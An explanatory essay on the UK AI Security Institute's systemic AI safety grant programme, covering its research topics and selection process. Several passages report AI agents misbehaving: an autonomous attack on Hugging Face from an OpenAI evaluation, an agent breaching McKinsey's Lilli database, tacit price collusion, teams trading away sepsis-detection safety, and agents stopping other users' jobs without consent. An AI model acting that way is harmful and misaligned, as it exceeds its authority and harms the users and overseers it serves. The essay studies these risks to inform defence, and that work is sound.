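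Insurance could reduce harm by making careless companies pay more. The UK list includes the question of how insurers might price both continuing harm to particular communities and rare catastrophes. Most projects on this question would fall outside the 2021 definition because they wouldn't require machine learning. An applicant could try to meet the definition by building a machine-learning model that audited AI developers and set their premiums. The 2021 paper mentions auditing tools for regulators as a possible addition to the field, so such a project might have qualified. The case for including it would rest on the audit, and the premiums would give companies a reason to act on the result.

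Training a model to be more factual is the only one of the five that both definitions exclude. The UK call excludes it explicitly. The nearest work in the 2021 paper is research on making models honest, which comes under monitoring. Hendrycks and his co-author define an honest model as one that outputs only what it believes to be true, so even an ignorant model can be honest. They prefer research on honesty because improving accuracy also makes a model more capable overall, and they do not want safety research to speed up the development of more powerful AI. Some of the factuality work that the UK institute left to model developers would therefore not have counted as good safety research by their standard either.

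### Where the definitions overlap

The contrast is weaker in several places than the tables suggest. The 2021 paper raises concerns about society's infrastructure as well as about AI systems. It warns that cyberattacks can destroy power grids and that machine learning may make attacks faster, more successful and harder to detect. In that passage the concern is harm from AI to society, as it is in the UK programme.

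Two later texts, the follow-up and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect the grid back to AI. They argue that attacks on national infrastructure could cause political turbulence and conflict between great powers, and that countries in conflict are more likely to build AI weapons and other unprecedented weapons. A blackout matters in this argument mainly as a step towards a much larger catastrophe, whereas the UK institute considered a blackout bad enough in itself. The two views can justify the same research, but they could lead a funder with little money to different choices. A funder worried about war between great powers would probably protect military networks before a regional water company, while one worried about everyday services might well do the opposite.

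The four authors also strongly support research outside machine learning, including work on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, and consider policy and governance integral to safe deployment. They say that their section on external safety is not exhaustive. Besides auditing tools, they mention that using machine learning to help people cooperate might emerge as a research area, but they do not develop the idea.

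The follow-up made cooperation a full part of systemic safety, under the name "cooperative AI". Hendrycks and his co-author rated it the most important of their three systemic areas and the least tractable. They hoped that AI agents disposed to cooperate could together restrain one that was trying to seize power. They also list criticisms, including that cooperation is too close to collusion and that more closely connected agents could spread failures faster.

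The UK call also includes cooperative AI, but focuses on the risks. The AI Security Institute uses the term for interactions between two AI agents, and invites tests of how agents might collude in different parts of society. The call ruled out work on the models, so training agents to be more cooperative would not qualify. A reputation system that let agents avoid partners with a bad record would fit both the call and the academic definition. The follow-up suggests such systems, which would work much like the other infrastructure for agents in the UK call.

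Cyberdefence is the clearest overlap, because both sides want AI that strengthens defenders. Hendrycks and his co-author record one criticism that funders should give this area only exploratory support before making large commitments. The UK's small first-round grants, which could lead to bigger ones, are consistent with that advice.

The UK text closest to the 2021 paper is the government's May 2024 guidance, which starts from the premise that danger also comes from a model's surroundings. The paper starts from much the same observation, that machine-learning systems do not exist in a vacuum.

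### Whether the institute drew on the paper

Despite the shared name, the institute's published texts do not show that it took its idea from the 2021 paper. Neither the October 2024 blog post on the AI Security Institute's website nor the list of example projects cites the paper. Three of the blog post's eight references are the works by Weidinger, Dobbe and Bernardi and their colleagues that the UK definition draws on. The others deal with sociotechnical approaches to AI, the assessment of whole AI-based systems, harm from AI agents, and "violet teaming", in which people use an AI model to build defences against the harm it could do. The blog post cites the violet-teaming article for its point about using frontier AI defensively, where a reference to the 2021 paper would have been most natural.

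The lack of citations does not rule out influence. Shahar Avin, who ran the UK programme, and Steinhardt both contributed to a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. The 2021 paper cites that report and a 2020 report on trustworthy AI development that Avin also co-wrote. The institute's staff may well have known the paper and borrowed the word "systemic" from it, but it is just as possible that both groups independently chose an ordinary English adjective for dangers that lie beyond a single model. An institute adapting the paper's agenda would probably have kept its direction on forecasting and decision-making, and none of the UK examples is about that, so direct borrowing seems less likely.

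### "Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense again. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on a model. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong in this category, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

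Like the UK programme, the EU's rules address harm from AI to society, but they place the duties on the company that provides the model. It has to evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The UK institute called most of this model safety and kept it out of its grants. The duty to keep a model secure is closer to the 2021 paper, which called for better cybersecurity partly to stop dangerous models from getting out. If many banks relied on the same model to approve loans, the Act's rules on systemic risk would apply to the model's provider. A UK grant could instead pay for a study of what would happen to the banks and their customers if the model failed.

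## What research the call asked for

In October 2024 the institute turned its broad definition into research questions. It listed five society-wide topics and ten sectors in which to study the effects of AI. It also invited applicants to propose problems it had missed.

### Five assumptions

The institute asked applicants to think two to five years ahead, roughly late 2026 to late 2029. It expected more of the economy to adopt AI models, models to become able to act on a user's behalf, and synthetic audio and video to improve. It also thought models might adapt more to each user's tastes and beliefs, and that they would interact with one another more often.

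Late 2026 is the early end of that range, and most of this has already happened. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users, although uptake was probably still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations that use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and some agents that deal with unknown parties on the open internet. By 2024, synthetic video was good enough for fraudsters to imitate a finance chief on a video call and take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, as *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Personalisation is harder to judge, because chatbots now commonly remember earlier conversations,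 but that does not show that they adapt to what a user believes.

### Monitoring systemic risk

The institute asked how people who notice a risk could get the information to people able to act on it, for instance through incident reporting. If a hospital, a court and a bank each record an odd error from the same model in the same week, each report looks minor, and without monitoring nobody sees that the errors share a cause. The institute also asked which societal systems AI was most likely to affect, and how the structure of the AI market changes the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so a fault at one of them could reach thousands of businesses at once.

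Medicine has a precedent for pooling such information. In the American Closed Claims Project, researchers used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop new safety measures for anaesthetists. Deaths fell sharply and premiums came down. An AI version would need a common format for reports and someone to analyse them. Companies may hesitate to report faults that could lead to lawsuits, so Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and voluntary, anonymous reporting of the rest.

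The institute also asked about simulations and stress tests because incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. The Bank of England will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms would cope with cyber incidents and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The best sign that monitoring works would be a warning that led someone to act before the harm spread. A rising count of reports is weaker evidence, since it may only reflect wider use of AI or more willingness to report.

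### Insurance that prices AI risk

The institute asked how markets could quantify risks such as those from AI agents, and how insurers could price them better. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning that it fell under ordinary policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. A company that deployed agents carelessly could therefore pay the same premium as a careful one.

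To set a price, an insurer would test the customer's system on realistic tasks and under attack, then estimate how often it will fail and at what cost. It would adjust the premium for safeguards and for the sector, and add a charge for the chance that many customers claim at once. After each claim, it would investigate the cause and revise its prices. Tests would have to replace much of the claims history insurers normally rely on. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so claims data would soon come from systems no longer in use.

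The charge for simultaneous claims is the difficult part. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £1 million claim in a year. It expects ten claims, totalling £10 million. If the failures are independent, there will almost always be fewer than 20 claims, and the insurer can plan for that. Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once. The expected loss is still £10 million, but the actual loss is either nothing or £1 billion.

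Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly what insurers publish. They found no product that covered the losses that would build up across the market if a shared model provider failed. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and in 52.7% of those they claimed to offer cover. That share is an upper bound, because a contract may cover less than its marketing suggests. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through American general and professional liability policies, and that most clients have not checked theirs.

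Insurance therefore looks more feasible for continuing harms than for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger. Their admission of this limit is more credible because their lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance. But excluding catastrophes would leave out the risks for which, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), companies' incentives to take care are most distorted.

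If pricing worked, insured companies would have fewer losses than similar uninsured ones. The historical evidence only partly supports this. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and insurers' inspectors helped, but legislators had already clarified liability and made insurance for workers compulsory, so the insurers' share of the improvement is hard to determine.

### Infrastructure for AI agents

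In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations, which turned out to be the source of the attack. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The companies discovered the connection only when their investigations converged.

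The identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring in the institute's call could all help when something goes wrong in a chain of AI agents. Suppose a customer's assistant asks a travel company's agent to change a booking, and that agent asks a payment agent to charge a card. If the payment agent charges the wrong card, an investigator has to trace the requests backwards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a suitable log entry, which records the identity of the agent that made the request, the task, the authority for it, the time and the outcome. Each entry also refers to the earlier request that led to it. Without that reference, the investigator could not prove that one request caused another, even if every record were accurate.

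An identifier that always revealed an agent's owner would let every website track people through their agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a less intrusive method, in which an affected party sends details of the interaction to the responsible vendor, which then traces the run that produced it. This requires the vendor to cooperate, and some attackers will resist being traced.

Parts of the infrastructure now exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists commercial identity services such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A in March 2026. But *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered delegation to agents from beginning to end. This may be because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation can impose rules on its own agents, and a group of organisations can agree on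 shared ones, but nobody governs agents that meet on the open internet.

Researchers could test the tools by staging an incident across several companies. They would measure how long it took to find and stop the responsible agent, and how often agents with false or missing identifiers escaped.

### How groups of agents fail

The institute also asked for research on how agents affect one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of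 the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them, which brings the average to $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment showed which one the agents would give up.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and about 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's result on another task.

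Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the software. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed fewer dangerous results and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker for the news recommender. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any file. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its benchmark was a single agent's choice, which may differ from a doctor's.

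Agents that work for different people have further problems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which users shared a scarce resource. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, mostly as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
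|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Instructions to insist on same-day appointments |
| Group meal or trip | Met a key request about twice as often as the team | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

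In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that could share patient notes but not send messages did better than teams that could do both. In larger groups sharing a computing budget, many agents never acted. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores, so a high group score can hide bad treatment of individual users.

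The group-booking result is the most useful for the institute's purpose. Agents placed orders before reading messages about what others wanted. When the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read them, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them unchanged. This fix changes the platform rather than the model, so it would fit the call. A lead agent is harder to arrange among strangers.

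Such budgets and calendars can run out when nobody controls their use, as fisheries and pastures can. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) refers to Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, who found that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring and graduated penalties. A platform for agents could copy both, but it would need identifiers to recognise repeat offenders.

### Circuit breakers and other governance tools

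Some failures will happen faster than people can respond. A circuit breaker stops an automated process when a measurement crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges do when they pause trading after a steep fall. The institute asked what an equivalent for AI would look like. For AI agents that make payments, the measurement might be the number of transfers per minute. The breaker would stop new transfers and preserve the logs, and people would decide when to restart. By July 2026, the Bank of England was considering "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

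The limit is a compromise, because a low one interrupts ordinary busy days and a high one may act too late to prevent damage. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. A bank can probably do without one trading agent for an hour, but halting an agent that dispatches ambulances could be worse than the fault unless staff are ready to take over. A fair trial would therefore replay both failures and normal days, and measure the harm from false alarms and restarts as well as the harm prevented.

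The institute asked what technical architecture would let national and international bodies monitor and respond to risks across sectors, and whether privacy-preserving technology could let them do this in real time. For example, banks might submit encrypted figures that a regulator could add up without seeing any one bank's total.

### Overreliance and underreliance

The fifth topic was how far people and organisations should depend on AI. The institute described systemic overreliance as many users or infrastructure companies acting on wrong outputs, or having no plan for when AI becomes unavailable. Underreliance is the opposite error, as when a hospital ignores a tool that would have caught more cancers.

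The institute suggested judging how much reliance on a model is acceptable by how critical the task is and how easily something else could replace the model. A council that drafts letters with a chatbot can go back to typing them, but a water company that controls its pumps with one provider's model needs a manual procedure and staff who have practised it. Regulators could use a map of such dependencies to decide where to require checks and backups.

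Two exercises could show whether those measures work. In the first, researchers insert errors into a simulated workflow and count how many errors the staff catch and how many correct outputs they reject. In the second, managers switch the tool off for a day and see which services stop.

### The ten sectors

The sector list in the AI Security Institute's examples shows how far the institute wanted applicants to look beyond computing.

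| Sector | Main concern | Research suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and media | Manipulated opinion, falling trust | Measure and strengthen trust; use AI to widen participation |
| Education | Poorer learning, disrupted assessment | Gather evidence; adapt teaching |
| Economy and labour | AI replacing workers | Retraining; tools that complement workers |
| Health and biosecurity | Unclear responsibility, biological attack | Identify who owns each risk; detect pathogens early |
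| Finance and insurance | Collusion, coordinated failure | Simulate failures; monitor markets |
| Law | Misunderstood tools, doubtful evidence | Train judges; assess possibly fake evidence |
| Emergency services | Misdirected resources, failure in a crisis | Data governance; staff training |
| Transport | Several systems failing together | Measure AI's share of the risk |
| Food, water and energy | Centralised control, wider disruption | Monitor and reduce the risk |
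| Communications and IT | Cyberattacks using AI | Automated detection and response |

The list mixes very different kinds of danger. For example, a poor lesson harms one class, and a better lesson can repair much of the damage. But the entries on finance, emergency services and transport mention that many systems could fail together, which is close to what "systemic risk" means in finance.

### Finance: collusion and correlated failure

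The institute warned that AI tools might collude without any human intending it. Suppose two brokers' pricing agents each charge £10 and serve 50 customers a day, earning £500. If one cuts its fee to £8, it attracts 80 customers and earns £640 that day. The next day its rival matches the cut, and from then on each earns £400 a day. Over ten days the agent that cut its fee makes £4,240, instead of the £5,000 it would have made at £10. An agent that learns from its profits may therefore keep fees high without communicating with its rival. Regulators who search for an agreement would find none, so the institute's suggestion of real-time market monitoring makes sense.

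The danger of correlated failure comes from similar agents reacting to the same news. If a falling price makes one agent sell, it probably makes the others sell too, and their sales push the price down further. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same problem in November (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a member of that committee, also warned of collusion and a threat to liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

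These are warnings about what could happen, but experiments outside finance support the mechanism. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents given the same warning about a road responded alike and lost time as a result, although they never communicated. Of the 240 human participants, 129 kept their average time below 60 minutes, while none of the agents did.

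In another experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could each request one of two services or wait. A group completed all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. Groups left capacity unused with all five models. Giving each agent a different random number, instead of the same one, reduced the loss. This suggests that a variety of models and inputs may be a safeguard in markets, and that a regulator who tests each bank's agent separately could miss the problem.

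The pattern could also occur in electricity markets. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario in which trading agents in a smart grid follow one another or tacitly collude. The scenario is a thought experiment, so researchers can use it to decide what to test, but it gives little evidence of how likely the failure is.

### Communications and IT: attack and defence

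In this sector, the institute was concerned that AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in digital and physical infrastructure, making attacks larger or allowing more people to carry them out. That concern has since become much more concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, which, according to Trout and colleagues, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. They also describe an autonomous agent that gained access in two hours to the database of Lilli, an internal AI platform with over 40,000 users at the consultancy McKinsey. The agent could have rewritten the instructions that governed the platform's AI.

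The institute wanted defensive tools that use information defenders have and attackers lack. A telephone company, for example, has its own source code, a map of its network and years of records showing normal traffic. It can run a capable model on all of this before an attacker finds a way in, and an automated detector can compare each new connection with the usual pattern.

Attackers have an advantage too, since they need only one flaw and the defender has to close them all. Repairs are especially slow in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, because an operator may have to shut down a plant to install one. If a tool finds 1,000 flaws and the company can repair only 100 a month, the list of unrepaired flaws becomes worth stealing. Researchers should therefore judge a defensive tool by whether operators close flaws before attackers use them, rather than by how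 many flaws it finds.

### The model problem: legal and medical advice

To show applicants how to frame a project, the institute worked through a detailed example about reliance on AI for legal and medical information. It asked how to classify and monitor that reliance and which tools might support an adequate level of it.

The argument starts with OpenAI's claim that more than 90% of the 500 largest American companies used GPT-4, as evidence of how widely AI had spread. The next step is research linking excessive reliance on AI to severe incidents. The tools also had benefits, such as lower costs and wider access, so withdrawing them would do harm as well. Chatbots that give legal and medical advice were becoming more common, and the institute expected them to influence more critical decisions within two to five years. Bad advice could clearly ruin one person's life, but its effect on a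 whole court system or health service was unclear. The opening figure is the weakest part of the argument, because a company counts as a user whether it runs its legal department on GPT-4 or has a few employees trying it out.

Public bodies and industry associations lacked scenarios for the effects on the two sectors, as well as usage data and a standard measure of appropriate reliance. A simple formula shows why all three matter:

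harmful actions = N × e × f × s

N is the number of consultations, e the share of answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that people act on, and s the share of those actions that have serious consequences. With invented values of one million consultations a month, 10%, 70% and 5%, the result is 3,500 such actions a month.

Existing research was mostly about how often models give wrong answers (e). Benchmarks such as MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law test whether a model can answer correctly, but they are an imperfect guide to real use because an exam question includes the relevant facts, while a worried patient may leave out the important one. For the amount of use (N), researchers had some collections of real chatbot conversations, but these were limited and nobody monitored use in a standard way. Measures of how often people rely on wrong answers (f) were missing.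 Research on reliance must also measure the share of correct answers that people reject, because otherwise a tool that made users distrust everything would look like a success.

Scenarios would show what happens when the values change together. If an update doubled the error rate of a popular model overnight, every clinic and law firm using it would be affected at once, and a second opinion from the same model would not help. The AI Security Institute noted that scenario work on advanced AI had remained qualitative, and pointed to climate science as an example of quantitative modelling. Researchers had proposed indicators for monitoring online information under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the institute knew of none for legal or medical advice.

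Agents complicate the formula because it assumes that a person receives advice and then decides what to do. In the clinic studied by Paliskara and colleagues, agents booked the appointments. When agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 failed an urgent patient, they often offered a substitute for an appointment, such as a waiting list or self-care advice. They did this for 53% of those patients when all the facts came in one call, and for 78% when the facts were spread over several calls. A test of medical knowledge would probably not reveal this, so researchers would have to record whether the patient saw a doctor in time.

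## How projects were chosen and supervised

The institute had to pick about 20 projects in ten weeks, in a field it had deliberately defined loosely. EPSRC and Innovate UK administered the peer review and the awards, but the institute made the final choice. It explained only some of its rules, and the others were probably due to the short schedule and the small size of each grant.

### Who could apply, and for how much

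Every project needed a lead who was employed in the UK. The employer could be an organisation registered for UKRI funding, such as a university, or a business, charity or other body that could lawfully receive a government subsidy. The UK government's May guidance had required only that researchers be "associated with" a host organisation. By October the programme's FAQ required the host to employ them, so nobody could apply as a private individual. Under this rule, UKRI could hold an institution responsible for the money, and each host had to check and approve its researchers' applications before the deadline.

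Researchers abroad could join as co-leads if they made a major intellectual contribution, but they could not take over if the UK lead left. A project with a foreign co-lead needed a UK lead eligible for EPSRC funding, so a company that wanted a foreign co-lead probably had to let a university lead the project. Up to 30% of a grant's cost could go to international partners, which meant up to £60,000 of a full-sized award. UKRI paid the UK organisation, which passed the money on and had to vet the foreign partner. The cap let the institute draw on foreign expertise while most of the money built up research in the UK, which was one of its aims.

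Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other, as long as the two together did not exceed a full-time job. The AI Safety Institute's listing seemed to apply the limit to lead organisations, but the FAQ explicitly allowed a host organisation any number of applications. Some funders give each university a quota, so the university has to screen out weaker proposals itself. The institute left that work to its reviewers, perhaps because it hoped to hear from groups it did not know, and a university's internal competition might have favoured established researchers.

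The £200,000 limit follows from dividing £4 million among 20 projects, and the 12-month limit from the institute's plan to use the results to guide a second phase. Late results would have been little help with that, so the grant conditions ruled out extensions, except in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and left the host to pay for any overrun. C2D3's copy of the call also promised computing resources where needed, the cost of which could otherwise have used up much of a small grant.

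### From application to decision

| Stage | What applicants supplied | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review and sift | The proposal and an approximate budget | Reviewers from outside UKRI and the institute |
| Expert panel | A detailed budget, the partners' contributions, and information for due diligence checks | A panel of experts |
| Final selection | Nothing further | The institute, using the panel's recommendations |

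According to the FAQ, the application process had two stages because the organisers expected many applications, given the breadth of the subject and the open eligibility rules. Applicants needed a detailed budget only for the second stage, which spared most of them the work of preparing one. Those who got through had about three and a half weeks, over Christmas, to submit it by 9 January 2025, and UKRI would not consider them further if they missed the deadline.

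UKRI recruited reviewers through an open request to researchers, industry and charities (UKRI, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, 2024). Volunteers had from 28 November to 5 December to respond and could expect about three hours' work. The request closed the day before applications did, so UKRI had to recruit reviewers without knowing how many it would need. If, to use invented numbers, UKRI received 300 applications and each needed three half-hour reviews, the reading would take 450 hours, or 150 volunteers at three hours each. Half an hour is enough to spot an off-topic proposal, but it is not long for judging one that combines hospital management with machine learning, and few volunteers would have known both fields.

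The panel then assessed every shortlisted application against all the criteria. Successful proposals had to be innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. According to the UK government's October announcement, assessors would also consider which problems the research could solve and which risks it addressed. Innovation and feasibility often conflict in a 12-month project, since an untried method is more likely to run late. Because the institute made the final choice, it could balance the set of projects. If the panel's five best proposals had all been about deepfakes, the institute could have replaced one of them with a lower-ranked study of the energy supply.

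### Drawing lots at the sift

According to the FAQ, the organisers might use partial randomisation to decide which applications reached the panel. Partial randomisation means drawing lots among applications that reviewers cannot reliably rank. In the invented round of 300, suppose three reviewers score each application out of 10 and the panel has time for 60. The 40 that average 8 or more go straight to the panel, and the 180 that average below 6 are rejected. The other 80 enter a draw for the remaining 20 places, so each has a 25% chance.

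Most funders that draw lots use the draw to award grants, but here it would only have decided which middle-band applications went to the panel. If the panel then chose 20 of its 60 applications regardless of how they had reached it, an application that clearly passed the sift would have a 33% chance of a grant and one in the middle band about 8%.

The case for a draw is that reviewers often disagree, particularly about proposals near the funding line, where their decisions matter most. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) note this pattern in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. More reviewers would make scores more consistent. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research funding works, measured consistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that it rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine (*A year in metascience (2025)*). But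 nine reviews for each application in the invented round would take 450 volunteers instead of 150.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder with a trustworthy statistical model of how scores relate to quality can never improve its expected result by drawing lots. It should fund the proposals with the highest expected quality, even if their lead is very small. In the paper's analysis, randomising makes sense when the funder cannot attach probabilities to its reviewers' errors and wants to protect itself against the worst case. Drawing lots can also save time, which may have been the stronger justification for a sift that lasted a week.

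Drawing lots in bands also creates cliff edges. In the example, an application averaging 7.67 has a 25% chance of reaching the panel. If one reviewer adds a single point, the average becomes 8 and the place is certain. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two existing lottery designs on review data from machine-learning conferences and found that one point from one reviewer could change a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose a chance that rises steadily with the score:

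p = min(1, max(0, w × u + b))

Here u is the proposal's score, from 0 to 1, and w sets how steeply its chance of selection rises with the score. The funder adjusts b until the chances add up to the number of places. With w = 2 and b = −0.6, a proposal scoring 0.4 has a 20% chance and one scoring 0.7 has an 80% chance. Proposals scoring 0.3 or below have no chance, and those scoring 0.8 or above are certain to be selected.

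### What other funders found

Since 2022, the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded grants of up to £10,000 by a draw among applications that pass a quality check, which about 60% do. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points, so most of the gain in awards seems to have come from the change in who applied. Greater demand also means that more applicants are turned down, and the British Academy funded 19% of applications in the 2025–26 round.

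The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, tried a three-band design much like the one in the example. It made 112 awards from 606 applications in 2023 and 2024. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) found that gaps in award rates between groups of applicants were typically about half as large as under the council's earlier schemes. The gaps were small enough that the improvement could be due to chance, and the council had changed other rules at the same time. Luck in the draw also narrowed one gap. The report calculated that a more typical draw would have left white applicants about 12 percentage points ahead of others, instead of about 9. A draw cannot correct bias in the earlier decision about who enters it, and panels had disproportionately scored applicants from under-represented groups as uncompetitive.

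The UK Metascience Unit concluded in June 2025, after its own simulations and trials, that the evidence was too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. It had better results with distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. This shortened the process by about three months. In August 2026 UKRI used the method for a call on AI technologies, on the grounds that applicants already know a call's scope and criteria. The method would suit a field with few established reviewers, although applicants have a motive to mark their rivals down.

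It is unclear whether the institute held a draw, since the FAQ says only that it might. The AI Security Institute's later grants page announces the 20 selected projects without mentioning a draw or giving the number of applications, so a rejected applicant could not tell from it whether they had scored too low or lost a draw.

### Supervision and open results

Once a project started, a project officer became its main contact with UKRI and the institute. Grant holders had to send quarterly updates on spending and on measures of progress agreed at the start, attend regular check-in meetings and workshops, and write a final report. They also had to tell the officer at once if spending departed from the plan by more than 5% of the year's funding, which is £10,000 on a full-sized grant. UKRI could suspend payments if reports were late or not good enough. This is close supervision for a small award,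 and a team of two or three people would have found the reporting and meetings a burden. But the institute would learn about a failing project within months, while there was still time to change it.

The meetings supported the research as well as financial oversight. Grant holders had to present unfinished work to each other, so a team studying courts could learn that a team studying hospitals had the same problem measuring reliance on AI. The May guidance also included a promise to connect grant holders with people inside and outside government who could use the results. One of the programme's aims was for governments to adopt new tools quickly, and officials are more likely to adopt a tool if they have had some say in its design.

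Grant holders had to release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone inspect, use and change the code. A hospital could check a free monitoring tool before relying on it, and another team could continue the work when the 12 months ended. The condition was less attractive to a start-up that hoped to sell its product. Open release could also be dangerous in some cases, since attackers could use a program that finds weak points in a water company's controls. UKRI could agree exceptions in writing, which would have been sensible for a tool like that.

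### The two success criteria

The FAQ says the primary criteria for the first phase are identifying promising directions for larger grants and forming a shared understanding of systemic AI safety among the grant holders and beyond. Neither requires a project to have made anyone safer, which is reasonable for exploratory work. A failed project could therefore still count as useful. For example, if a team found that hospitals would not share records of AI errors, the institute would know not to spend £2 million on a study that needed those records.

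The first criterion is easier to check than shared understanding, because it depends on whether larger grants follow. But a funder can continue a line of work because it likes the researchers, so the institute would also need to show which finding justified the extra money. One test of shared understanding would be to give all the grant holders the same list of borderline projects at the start and end of the year and ask which count as systemic AI safety. If their answers converged, that would be much better evidence than good attendance at workshops. The institute did not publish such a measure with the criteria.

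### What £200,000 and a year can establish

A small project can show that a problem exists. If researchers find that a ward in one hospital cannot dispense medicines when its AI system goes down, other hospitals have a reason to check for the same problem. Small projects can also produce a prototype, a new measure or a first dataset.

They are much worse at showing that a problem is rare. Suppose researchers examine ten hospitals chosen at random and find no such fault. If 26% of all hospitals had the fault, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the ten did, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The researchers could therefore rule out a fault affecting half the sector, but not one affecting a fifth of it. Hospitals that volunteer for a study are probably better run than average, so finding no fault in them is even weaker evidence that the fault is rare.

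Rare failures are even harder to study. If an AI system has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, researchers who watch 20 independent systems for 12 months have about an 82% chance of seeing no serious failures. If all 20 run on the same model and fail together, that chance rises to 99%. Researchers would therefore learn very little about the simultaneous failures that worried the institute most by observing systems directly for a year. A small team would do better to simulate a failure or stage an exercise, and then state which assumptions the result depends on.

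Experiments on people are more affordable. Suppose users act on 70% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and a warning label might reduce this to 60%. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A £200,000 grant could pay for that experiment online. Recruiting 720 doctors would be much harder, and the online result might not hold for a tired doctor at the end of a shift.

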